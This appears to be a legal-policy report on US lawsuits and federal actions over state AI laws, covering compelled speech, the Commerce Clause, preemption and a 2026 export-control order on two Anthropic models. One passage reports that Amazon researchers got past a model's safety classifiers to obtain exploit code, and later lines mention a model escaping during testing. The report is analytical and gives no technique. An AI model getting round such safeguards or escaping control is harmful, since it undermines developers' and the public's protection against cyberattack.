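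The first argument, that liability for unintended unequal results unconstitutionally forces companies to discriminate, would also cast doubt on part of federal civil rights law if it were accepted. Federal employment law has made employers liable for such results since 1971, and Congress wrote that rule into statute in 1991. A court could have accepted the second, narrower argument by striking out the exemption and leaving the duty of care in place.

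The government also had a procedural reason to choose equal protection. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the United States has an unconditional right to join an equal protection case if its attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico admitted the government on that basis the same day, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Frontier safety laws such as SB 53 do not classify people by race or sex, so the government could not easily use this route against them. It would need a court's permission to join a company's suit or have to sue in its own name.

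Commentators disagree about whether the Task Force was behind the intervention, and the public record does not settle the question. A commentary published by the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, credits the Task Force with winning its first legal challenge. Cooper and colleagues are more cautious. They think the intervention "could well be a product" of the executive order, but point out that the Justice Department's announcement did not mention the Task Force and that its complaint did not discuss effects on other states. The announcement quoted the heads of the department's Civil Rights and Civil Divisions (Justice Department, 2026). The January memo names only the Civil Division as a member of the Task Force, although it allows the attorney general to add others.

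### A promise not to enforce, then a repeal

On the day the federal government joined the case, the parties asked the court to pause it. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the law, and a magistrate judge approved the arrangement on April 27 without examining any of xAI's claims. The Washington Legal Foundation commentary overstates this when it describes the court as "fully" blocking enforcement.

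The arrangement is generous to developers. Weiser may not start enforcement, or even an investigation, over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. The promise also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. Cooper and colleagues describe it as a promise to xAI, but the order does not limit it to xAI, so other companies could try to rely on it too.

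Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, five weeks after xAI sued. It governs "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences consequential decisions. Its main provisions cover transparency, documentation and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and CFO Dive, a trade publication, reports that it drops every reference to the term. In effect, Colorado replaced a rule about model outputs with something closer to a disclosure rule.

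Colorado's leaders already wanted to change the law before xAI sued, so regulatory chill, meaning that the state gave way because it feared the lawsuit, does not fully explain the change. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, Weiser had called it "really problematic" in August 2025, and a working group that Polis convened had published a proposed replacement three weeks before the suit. xAI and the Justice Department made the change more urgent. The suit probably helped bring it about, since no bill to amend the law was before the legislature when xAI filed, with about a month of the session left.

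The case remains open. The docket, last updated on November 16, shows no request for an injunction and no ruling on the merits. Weiser's office published draft rules for the new law on August 11 and must adopt final ones before January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. On November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the law's effective date. If the office adopts the rules in late December, xAI will have until late January to seek its injunction, so Weiser will still be bound by his promise when the law takes effect.

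Businesses want firmer protection than that. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that the office's stated focus on "egregious and intentional violations" does not bind the office later. He asks for a delay of at least 12 months after the final rules.

xAI may have little left to fight about. Without the duty of care and the diversity exemption, its viewpoint and equal protection claims have lost most of their target. It could amend its complaint to attack the new documentation duties, in which case the suit would start to resemble the one over AB 2013.

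In the same session, however, Colorado passed the Chatbot Safety Act, which requires chatbot operators to protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence, and to have procedures for users who mention suicide. These duties concern what a chatbot tells people at least as directly as SB 24-205 did.

### Minnesota's ban on fake nudes

Minnesota's HF 1606 is much blunter than Colorado's law. It forbids website operators, software developers and others from letting users generate a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not in the original photo. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) calls it the first such ban in the country. The state senate passed it unanimously, and all but one member of the house supported it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's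 AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Victims can sue for damages, and the state can seek penalties of up to $500,000. According to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), that maximum applies to each "access, download, or use", so a single edited picture could cost a company $500,000.

Governor Tim Walz signed the law in May 2026, and it took effect on August 1. xAI sued on July 27 and asked for an emergency order on July 29, three days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank denied the request on July 31, writing that xAI's delay of nearly three months "suggests that harm is not immediate".

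On September 4 the judge also refused a preliminary injunction. According to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* from AI Challenge Watch, which tracks suits against state AI laws, he relied mainly on the delay, found no irreparable harm and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of hardships favored the state.

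xAI appealed the same day, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, suspended enforcement while the appeal continues. Its order was one sentence long. A court considering such a request normally asks whether the appeal is likely to succeed, so the judges may have seen merit in the speech claim. They may also have thought that Frank should have addressed it. In a 2012 case about Minnesota's campaign finance law, the full Eighth Circuit said that a likely First Amendment violation generally satisfies the other requirements for an injunction. Frank's approach of deciding on delay and hardship alone was therefore open to attack.

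When a company sues late, the state can argue that the company created its own emergency. New York and Illinois could make this argument against a developer that waited until late December to challenge their frontier laws, months after they were signed. A developer that sued over SB 53 now would have to explain why it had complied for most of a year. Techdirt, however, thought it odd to infer from xAI's late filing that the harm was not immediate, given the size of the penalties.

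On the merits, the main dispute is likely to be over how much the law covers. Techdirt, a critic of both Elon Musk and nudification apps, argues that the law goes beyond images made without consent and could apply to someone who edits a photo of themselves. It cites a 2020 decision in which Minnesota's supreme court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images without consent. That law survived strict scrutiny largely because it was narrow. It applied only if the person sharing the image knew, or had reason to know, that the subject had not consented, and it exempted matters such as news reporting. xAI says HF 1606 instead imposes "strict liability and no safe harbor", meaning that a developer would be liable however careful it had been.

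The ACLU of Minnesota, a civil liberties group, supported an earlier version of the bill but opposed the final one because it thought the bill struck the wrong balance between free speech and victims' remedies. Minnesota has a strong interest in stopping this abuse, and a law limited to images made without consent would be much easier to defend.

### Is a model's output speech?

Both cases depend on whether the First Amendment protects what an AI model produces and, if so, whose speech it is. xAI relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent the challenges to those laws back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority also explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's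 posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not override those choices just because it wants a different balance of views.

xAI argues that AI developers exercise the same editorial discretion. They choose the training data, write or approve model answers for the system to learn from, rank its responses, and give it standing instructions about tone and politics. In one example from the complaint, a developer in Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets trains its model to call a local player the best in basketball. NetChoice, the trade association that brought the *Moody* case, praised xAI's suit and described Colorado's law as a mandate on "editorial discretion".

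The argument is convincing for deliberate choices. xAI publishes an instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well supported, and a law banning that instruction would clearly interfere with xAI's expression. The argument is less convincing for outputs that nobody chose, which make up much of what a model produces. xAI cites a test in which several chatbots were asked whether to walk or drive to a gas station 100 feet away to get gas for a car. Only Grok answered "drive", and xAI infers that the others have "some form of eco-bias", but a simpler explanation is that they missed the point of the question.

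*Moody* leaves room for this objection. The majority said it was not addressing feeds that respond only to users' behavior and apply no content standards of the platform's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool decide what that means. A chatbot's answers are further removed from human choice, because its developer does not see them before the user does. But video game designers cannot foresee everything that happens in play either, and the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the First Amendment protects video games.

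xAI has a second argument that does not need an author. The First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on delivering communist propaganda from abroad because of the rights of the Americans it was addressed to, whatever rights the foreign authors had. On this view, Grok's users have a right to its answers even if nobody wrote them. This also helps the company avoid an awkward consequence of the editorial argument, since a developer that claims every answer as its own speech makes it easier for people to sue it for defamation.

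A federal judge in Florida doubted both arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a companion chatbot, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared chatbots to other protected media without explaining why the words a language model strings together are expressive. She also let Garcia treat the app as a product, as long as her claims concerned defects in its design and not the ideas it conveyed.

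*Garcia* is weak authority because it was an early ruling by one trial judge, who left the question open, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before any appeals court could review it. But it shows that a court may want more than an analogy.

Judges have more readily treated AI output as speech when a person uses AI to make something to show to others. In October 2024 a federal judge in California blocked most of a state law on deceptive election deepfakes after a man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. The pictures covered by HF 1606 are in this sense closer to ordinary speech than a score Grok gives a job applicant, although they can do far more harm to the person shown.

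### A duty to refuse help with biological weapons

None of the frontier laws described earlier requires a model to refuse a particular request. If a state required models to refuse to help anyone build a biological weapon, xAI's theory would cover that rule too. The company argues that every choice it makes in developing Grok is expressive, and its complaint lists filters that catch instructions for weapons of mass destruction among the choices developers make. If a state may not dictate Grok's guardrails on fairness, it would at least have to justify requiring Grok to refuse requests for help with biological weapons.

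The state would start from a better position than Colorado did, because the rule takes no side in a political debate and has no exemption for favored views. It also requires the model to withhold content, so the company would not have to express a message it rejects. But the rule would still depend on the content of a model's output, which normally leads to strict scrutiny.

One reply is that this kind of speech has little or no protection. The First Amendment does not protect speech integral to a crime, and since 1999 federal law has made it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction knowing that the person intends to use it for violence. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed the families of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But these exceptions depend on the speaker's knowledge or intent, and a model's developer usually knows nothing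 about the user. General knowledge of biology is also protected, and the same answer about growing a bacterium might help a student or a terrorist.

A 2025 Supreme Court decision may help the state with this problem. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornography sites. It applied only intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted speech that minors have no right to see and burdened adults only incidentally. A state could similarly argue that its rule targets unprotected help with a crime, and that a model's wrongful refusals of legitimate questions are an incidental burden. Courts might not extend the decision that far, because *Paxton* relied on a long tradition of shielding children.

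The state could also treat the rule as regulating conduct. This would suit AI agents that carry out tasks such as ordering DNA or running laboratory equipment, since a law against those actions would hardly involve speech. Step-by-step coaching through a failed experiment falls between speech and conduct. Appeals courts have dealt with a similar mixture in computer code, which they treat as speech but allow governments to regulate for what it does, under intermediate scrutiny.

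*Garcia* suggests treating the safeguard as part of a product's design, like a guard on a saw. A developer would object that this design consists of what the model will and will not say. A court is more likely to accept the comparison if the law requires the developer to test for a danger and take reasonable precautions, but leaves the content of the answers to the developer.

| What the law requires | How a court might see it | Likely test |
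|---|---|---|
| The model must not discuss dangerous pathogens | A ban on a subject | Strict scrutiny, which the law would probably fail |
| The model must refuse practical help with making a biological weapon | A limit on speech that assists a crime | Uncertain: strict or intermediate |
| The developer must test for this danger and take reasonable precautions | Product design | Rational link, unless the court sees an indirect speech rule |
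| An agent must not order materials or run equipment for such a weapon | Conduct | Rational link |

Even under strict scrutiny, a narrow duty to refuse could survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test and still upheld a federal ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, including advice on peaceful methods. The Court said the government does not need conclusive proof when it acts to prevent harm in matters of national security, a standard unusually favorable to precautionary rules. But it was deferring to Congress and the executive on foreign affairs, and a state legislature could not expect the same deference.

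A challenger would then propose less restrictive measures, such as prosecuting people who misuse a model or making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. The state could answer that prosecution comes too late for a pandemic and that screening does not catch every supplier. The state would need evidence that models give help that a search engine does not, because if the same instructions were freely available elsewhere, making models withhold them would burden speech and prevent little harm. An obvious source of that evidence is the risk assessments and test results that developers now produce under disclosure and testing rules.

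## The interstate commerce argument against state frontier laws

Among its claims against Colorado, xAI argues that a state may not regulate AI work done entirely outside its borders. This claim is untested, but it could affect every kind of frontier rule. A developer usually trains one model and offers it across the country, so if California or New York sets conditions on it, people in the other 48 states use a product shaped by laws they never voted on.

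The argument rests on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court has inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even where Congress has passed no law. The leading modern case, a dispute about pork, makes this argument hard to win.

### California's pork rule

In November 2018 about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs, or their offspring, if the breeding pigs lived in spaces too small to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around. The rule applies wherever the farm is, and California imports almost all its pork.

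Two farming groups sued, estimating that farmers would need between $290 million and $348 million in extra capital and that production costs at the farm would rise by 9.2%. They also argued that farmers would have to comply even if they did not want to sell in California, because processors cut up each pig and send the parts to buyers in many states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold the dismissal of the case, so the producers lost before they could present any evidence.

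### What survives of the three doctrines

The ban on discrimination still applies in full. A state may not favor its own businesses over out-of-state competitors, and the producers conceded that Proposition 12 did not do so. A developer would probably have to concede the same about the frontier laws, which apply to companies above certain levels of computation and revenue, wherever they are based. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so much of SB 53's burden falls on local companies.

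The bar on regulating beyond a state's borders, known as extraterritoriality, is now narrow. The producers asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere, and all nine justices refused. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, noted that many state laws, maybe most, influence behavior in other states. Income taxes, for example, lead some people and companies to move.

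Gorsuch read the older cases as being about protectionism. In one, Connecticut had made out-of-state beer sellers promise that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighboring states. Courts may still strike down price controls of that kind, and in 2025 the Eighth Circuit blocked a Minnesota drug-price law for this reason. A state also risks losing if it directly regulates deals between people who have no connection with it, as Illinois did with the corporate takeover law at issue in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982).

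The third doctrine is a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, which would have forced the company to build a $200,000 plant it did not need. The Court struck down the order. Under the test, even a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits", meaning the benefits the state claims.

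The justices in *Ross* divided over *Pike* in an unusual way:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Barrett | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| Can judges weigh that kind of burden against benefits such as animal welfare? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Sotomayor, Kagan | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |

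The producers needed the same five justices to find both that the burden was substantial and that judges could do the weighing. Five accepted the first point and six the second, but only four accepted both.

*Pike* therefore survives, though lawyers disagree about how much of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) concludes that future challengers must allege discrimination before a court will weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. That seems too strong. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, whose vote the majority needed, wrote that failing to allege discrimination did not doom the producers' claim. The four dissenters also thought that *Pike* covers nondiscriminatory laws.

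### Why a model might differ from a pig

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so has a financial interest in lighter rules, published a detailed argument that AI laws can fail this test. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) criticizes Colorado's law, a California bill on automated decisions, and New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it, before the governor signed it. The paper does not mention SB 53, but much of the argument would apply to that law.

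Gorsuch stressed that a pork producer could convert all its farms, keep a separate supply for California, or leave the California market. Perault and Ramaswamy's best argument is that some AI developers have no equivalent options. If a company in Washington State releases an open model, which anyone can download and build on, it cannot stop someone else from offering a service based on the model in New York. The company might be liable in a state where it has no customers. It also cannot write a safety plan for New York alone, because the plan describes the same model everywhere. And it may be unable to pass on the cost of compliance, since the leading chatbots all have free versions.

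This argument fits the dissent in *Ross* well. Chief Justice John Roberts thought the pork rule went beyond ordinary side effects because it forced even farmers who did not want to sell in California to comply. The developer of an open model is arguably worse off than those farmers, because it has no practical way to stay out of the state.

Perault and Ramaswamy also question the RAISE Act's benefits. They say it demands procedures and paperwork that a malicious developer could complete while still selling something dangerous. They also say small companies might spend time on catastrophic risk instead of fixing more common safety problems.

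Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, told a House subcommittee that "a pig is a pig", whereas a model trained to meet one state's rules will differ from a model trained to meet another's (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025). A training run can last months and cost a great deal, so a developer cannot afford one for each of the 50 states. He argues that the developer will train one model to satisfy the strictest state, and that people in the other states will get that model too, perhaps later than they would have otherwise. He concludes that only the federal government should regulate the development of frontier models, and that states should regulate how people use them.

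The problem would be worst if two states made incompatible demands, for example if one required models to refuse certain medical questions and another forbade them to refuse. In a similar case in 1959, the Court struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to use a different type of mudguard from those required elsewhere. Drivers would have had to stop for two to four hours to change them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court left open in *Ross* how judges should treat conflicting state requirements, so a developer caught between two such laws would have a much better case than the pork producers did.

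### Publishing a document is not retraining a model

The main reply is that the pork producers lost in *Ross* despite alleging high national costs. Frazier argues that *Ross* differs because California had not made farmers change their whole production process. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, described "massive changes" to pig farming throughout the United States, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett voted against the producers even though she agreed that they had plausibly alleged pervasive costs.

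Frazier also relies on the principle that all states are equal, which he thinks should stop a large state from imposing its preferences on the rest. Gorsuch used the same principle to reach the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that if a law became suspect because California's market is too valuable to leave, voters in small states would have more power to regulate local sales than voters in large ones.

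None of the three frontier statutes, in California, New York and Illinois, requires a developer to train its model differently. A developer can publish one framework for all three states. The deadlines for reporting incidents differ but do not conflict, because a company that meets New York's also meets California's. Illinois also requires an audit, which the other two laws do not prohibit.

The final RAISE Act also addresses several of Perault and Ramaswamy's complaints. They feared that a New York lawsuit could stop a developer elsewhere from releasing an open model, but New York dropped its bar on releases in the 2026 revision. Most duties now apply only to large developers, so few of the startups they worried about would have to comply.

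Even for rules about output, the figure of 50 training runs is probably too high. A company that runs its model on its own servers can often add filters or instructions for users in a particular state without retraining it. It loses that option when it releases the model for others to run, so open models remain the hardest case for the states.

SB 53 has one weakness that Proposition 12 lacked. Its definition of a frontier developer does not mention California, whereas the pork rule applied to meat sold in the state. SB 53 also requires reports on the risks of internal use, which may involve no sale. A developer with no business in California could argue that its case resembles *Edgar*. A court could avoid the problem by reading the law as limited to companies with a real connection to California, which all the leading American developers have.

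### A *Pike* comparison with invented figures

This example uses illustrative figures, not estimates of real costs or risks, to show the difference between publishing and retraining.

Suppose five large developers operate in a state, and an AI catastrophe would cost the state's residents $50 billion. Without any rule, the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year. One possible rule would require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, which would lower the chance to 0.95%. Another would require each developer to train a separate, safer model for the state every year, which would lower it to 0.5%.

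| Illustrative yearly figures | Publish and report | Train a separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per developer | $4 million | $1 billion |
| Cost for five developers | $20 million | $5 billion |
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe | 0.05 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Expected local loss avoided | $25 million | $250 million |
| Cost per $1 of local benefit | $0.80 | $20 |

Each rule's expected benefit is the $50 billion loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability. The training rule prevents ten times as much expected harm as the publication rule but costs 250 times as much. A judge could reasonably call the burden of the training rule, but not that of the publication rule, clearly excessive.

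A court might not even reach the balancing stage when it reviews the publication rule. The challenger must first show a substantial burden, and $20 million is less than a tenth of what the pork producers said they would have to spend. Four justices thought that even the producers' allegations did not meet that requirement.

However, the result for the publication rule is sensitive to the assumptions. If publishing lowered the risk by only 0.005 percentage points, the benefit would be $2.5 million and each dollar of benefit would cost $8. Nobody can measure a safety plan's effect on catastrophic risk that precisely. Gorsuch objects to *Pike* on similar grounds, that judges are poorly placed to make such comparisons, and under his approach the law would stand.

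A state law can also survive an interstate commerce challenge when the evidence of risk is incomplete. In *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld Maine's ban on importing live baitfish, which might have carried parasites into its waters. The ban openly discriminated against other states, so Maine had to meet a much harder test than the one in *Pike*, but the Court accepted that a state may guard against "imperfectly understood environmental risks" that might turn out to be negligible. The pork producers conceded a similar point about health risks from goods sold in a state. A precautionary rule that treats all developers alike should be easier to defend than the baitfish ban.

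The commerce claim against SB 53 and the RAISE Act looks weak. It would be much stronger against a law that dictated how developers train their models, especially if another state required the opposite.

### Why an executive order cannot displace state law

Gorsuch told the pork producers that if they needed a single national rule, they should ask Congress for one. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can list the state laws it displaces. Courts can also find that a state law is overridden because it conflicts with a federal one, or because federal regulation of the field is so complete that it leaves the states no room to regulate.

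The president can direct federal agencies, but his orders can override state law only if they rest on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given him, and no statute authorizes him to cancel state AI laws. The December 2025 order therefore works indirectly. The AI Litigation Task Force can ask a judge to strike down a state law, but it has to win on existing law, including the commerce arguments above.

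The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress gave them, and Congress set up the commission to regulate communications by wire and radio. A developer that relied on such a standard to avoid complying with SB 53 would first have to show that the commission's powers extend to safety reports about AI models.

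The order gave the Federal Trade Commission the narrower task of explaining, in a policy statement, when the federal ban on deceptive practices displaces state laws that make models alter truthful answers. That theory targets rules on model output, like Colorado's, and would do little against a duty to publish a safety plan. Policy statements also do not bind the courts.

### What Congress has considered

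Congress first tried to block state AI laws without setting federal rules to replace them. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation. Supporters later shortened it to five years and added exceptions, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Bullock 2025, *AI Federalism*). Republicans tried and failed to revive the idea in that year's defense bill.

Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that the federal government should ideally take the lead on frontier development, but he argues that Congress should preempt only the kinds of state law that it replaces with federal law. Federal transparency duties for frontier developers could justify preempting the matching part of SB 53, but not state laws on self-driving cars. He gives the example of nuclear power, where federal law controls plant construction, operation and radiation safety, but many state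 rules on other matters still apply to nuclear plants.

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing "any law or regulation specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026).

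The draft's reach would depend largely on the meaning of "development". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would not preempt laws of general applicability or rules that apply after deployment, but could displace all three state frontier laws. A state could still argue that some duties in its law survive, such as reporting an incident that involves a model already on the market. Trahan's office believes the draft would also displace AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is fighting, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If so, enacting the draft could give xAI much of what it wants, at least for three years, whatever the Ninth Circuit decides.

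The draft met opposition from industry, civil society and labor. The White House was also skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the developer's size. According to the sponsors' summary, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill aims to avoid a patchwork of state rules. How far such an act displaces state law depends on its preemption clause. Without a clear one, courts often treat federal safety duties as a minimum that states may exceed.

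A federal law of this kind would end most arguments about interstate commerce, since Congress has the power to regulate a national market. A developer could still bring the same compelled-speech claim against a federal duty to publish risk assessments, because the First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states.

Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

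### Why developers have not sued

No developer, trade association or federal agency appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act has not yet taken effect, and a challenge could still come before it does. SB 53 already applies, and even xAI, which has sued three states over other AI laws, has published the framework that SB 53 requires.

The most likely reason is that complying takes little extra work. The leading developers were already publishing safety documents, and SB 53 largely lets them choose their own methods and thresholds. Bullock wrote in November 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers. A company that sued would also have to explain publicly why it objects to describing its plans for preventing a catastrophe, and if it lost, the precedent could help other states. Some developers also support the law. Anthropic, for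 example, endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it.

An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, objects that state rules on training affect people everywhere because developers do not train separate models for each state. But it praises SB 53 for requiring regular reviews of its definitions, which makes the law less likely to become outdated.

In August 2026, OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked for the law to be extended to models in training or evaluation. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major developer to call for changes to the law. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, and OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Its definition of a serious incident is narrow, since the model's conduct must be capable of bypassing another organization's security controls and compromising that organization's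 confidential information.

This request weakens the claim that developers cannot operate under state rules on training, since one of the largest developers has asked for one. It does not settle the legal question, because a company cannot waive its competitors' rights. OpenAI's amendment would be easier to attack under the Commerce Clause than the current SB 53, because it would regulate what happens inside a developer's systems before any product reaches California. The June draft in Congress would also probably preempt it as a rule on development. California's best defense would be that a model that escapes during testing in another state can still break into computers in California.

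## The June 2026 US order restricting two Anthropic models

The state frontier laws let developers decide whether to release a model, but on June 12, 2026, the federal government overrode that decision without passing a new law. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic did not sue, and Commerce lifted the order within three weeks, apparently before any judge had ruled on it.

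### Almost three weeks without Fable

Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public on June 9 with heavy safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that this could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

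Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. The company later ran the same task on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's view.

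The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* reports that Anthropic needed a license to send either model abroad, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person inside the United States. The requirement had no end date. Foreign persons included Anthropic's own staff on work visas but not permanent residents. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it ended access for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models.

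On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable became available again the next day. S&P Global (2026) calls this a partial reversal, but the letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* ends the license requirement for both models.

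By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, and computing power for research.

### OpenAI's delay and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to design a voluntary process for developers to share advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release. Three agencies, including the National Security Agency, were to write a classified benchmark of hacking ability and use it to decide which models the process covers, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order states that it does not authorize the creation of a licensing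 system.

In late June, before this process existed, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI agreed to the request. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its cooperation voluntary but did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

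OpenAI may not have felt it had a choice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without approval, according to sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI released it broadly on July 9. A White House official denied that the government had given approval, saying "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

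The White House says it finalized the review framework on August 1, but it had not published the text by October 13. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework. On September 1 it sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act and requested a preliminary injunction, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

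The court does not appear to have ruled in the suit. If Protect Democracy wins, it will get documents, but the review process will stay in place. Those documents might still give a developer or customer the basis for a challenge, particularly if they show that the government has no legal authority to hold a model back.

### Why the companies complied

Anthropic had little choice but to comply on the first evening, because the order took effect at once and a willful breach of export control law can bring up to 20 years in prison. The company could have sued the following week, but negotiating probably looked faster. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic relies on federal contracts and had recently filed to sell shares to the public. Investors would worry about a company whose best product the government could switch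 off. The government also had a reason to settle, since a long ban could have weakened confidence in the American AI industry.

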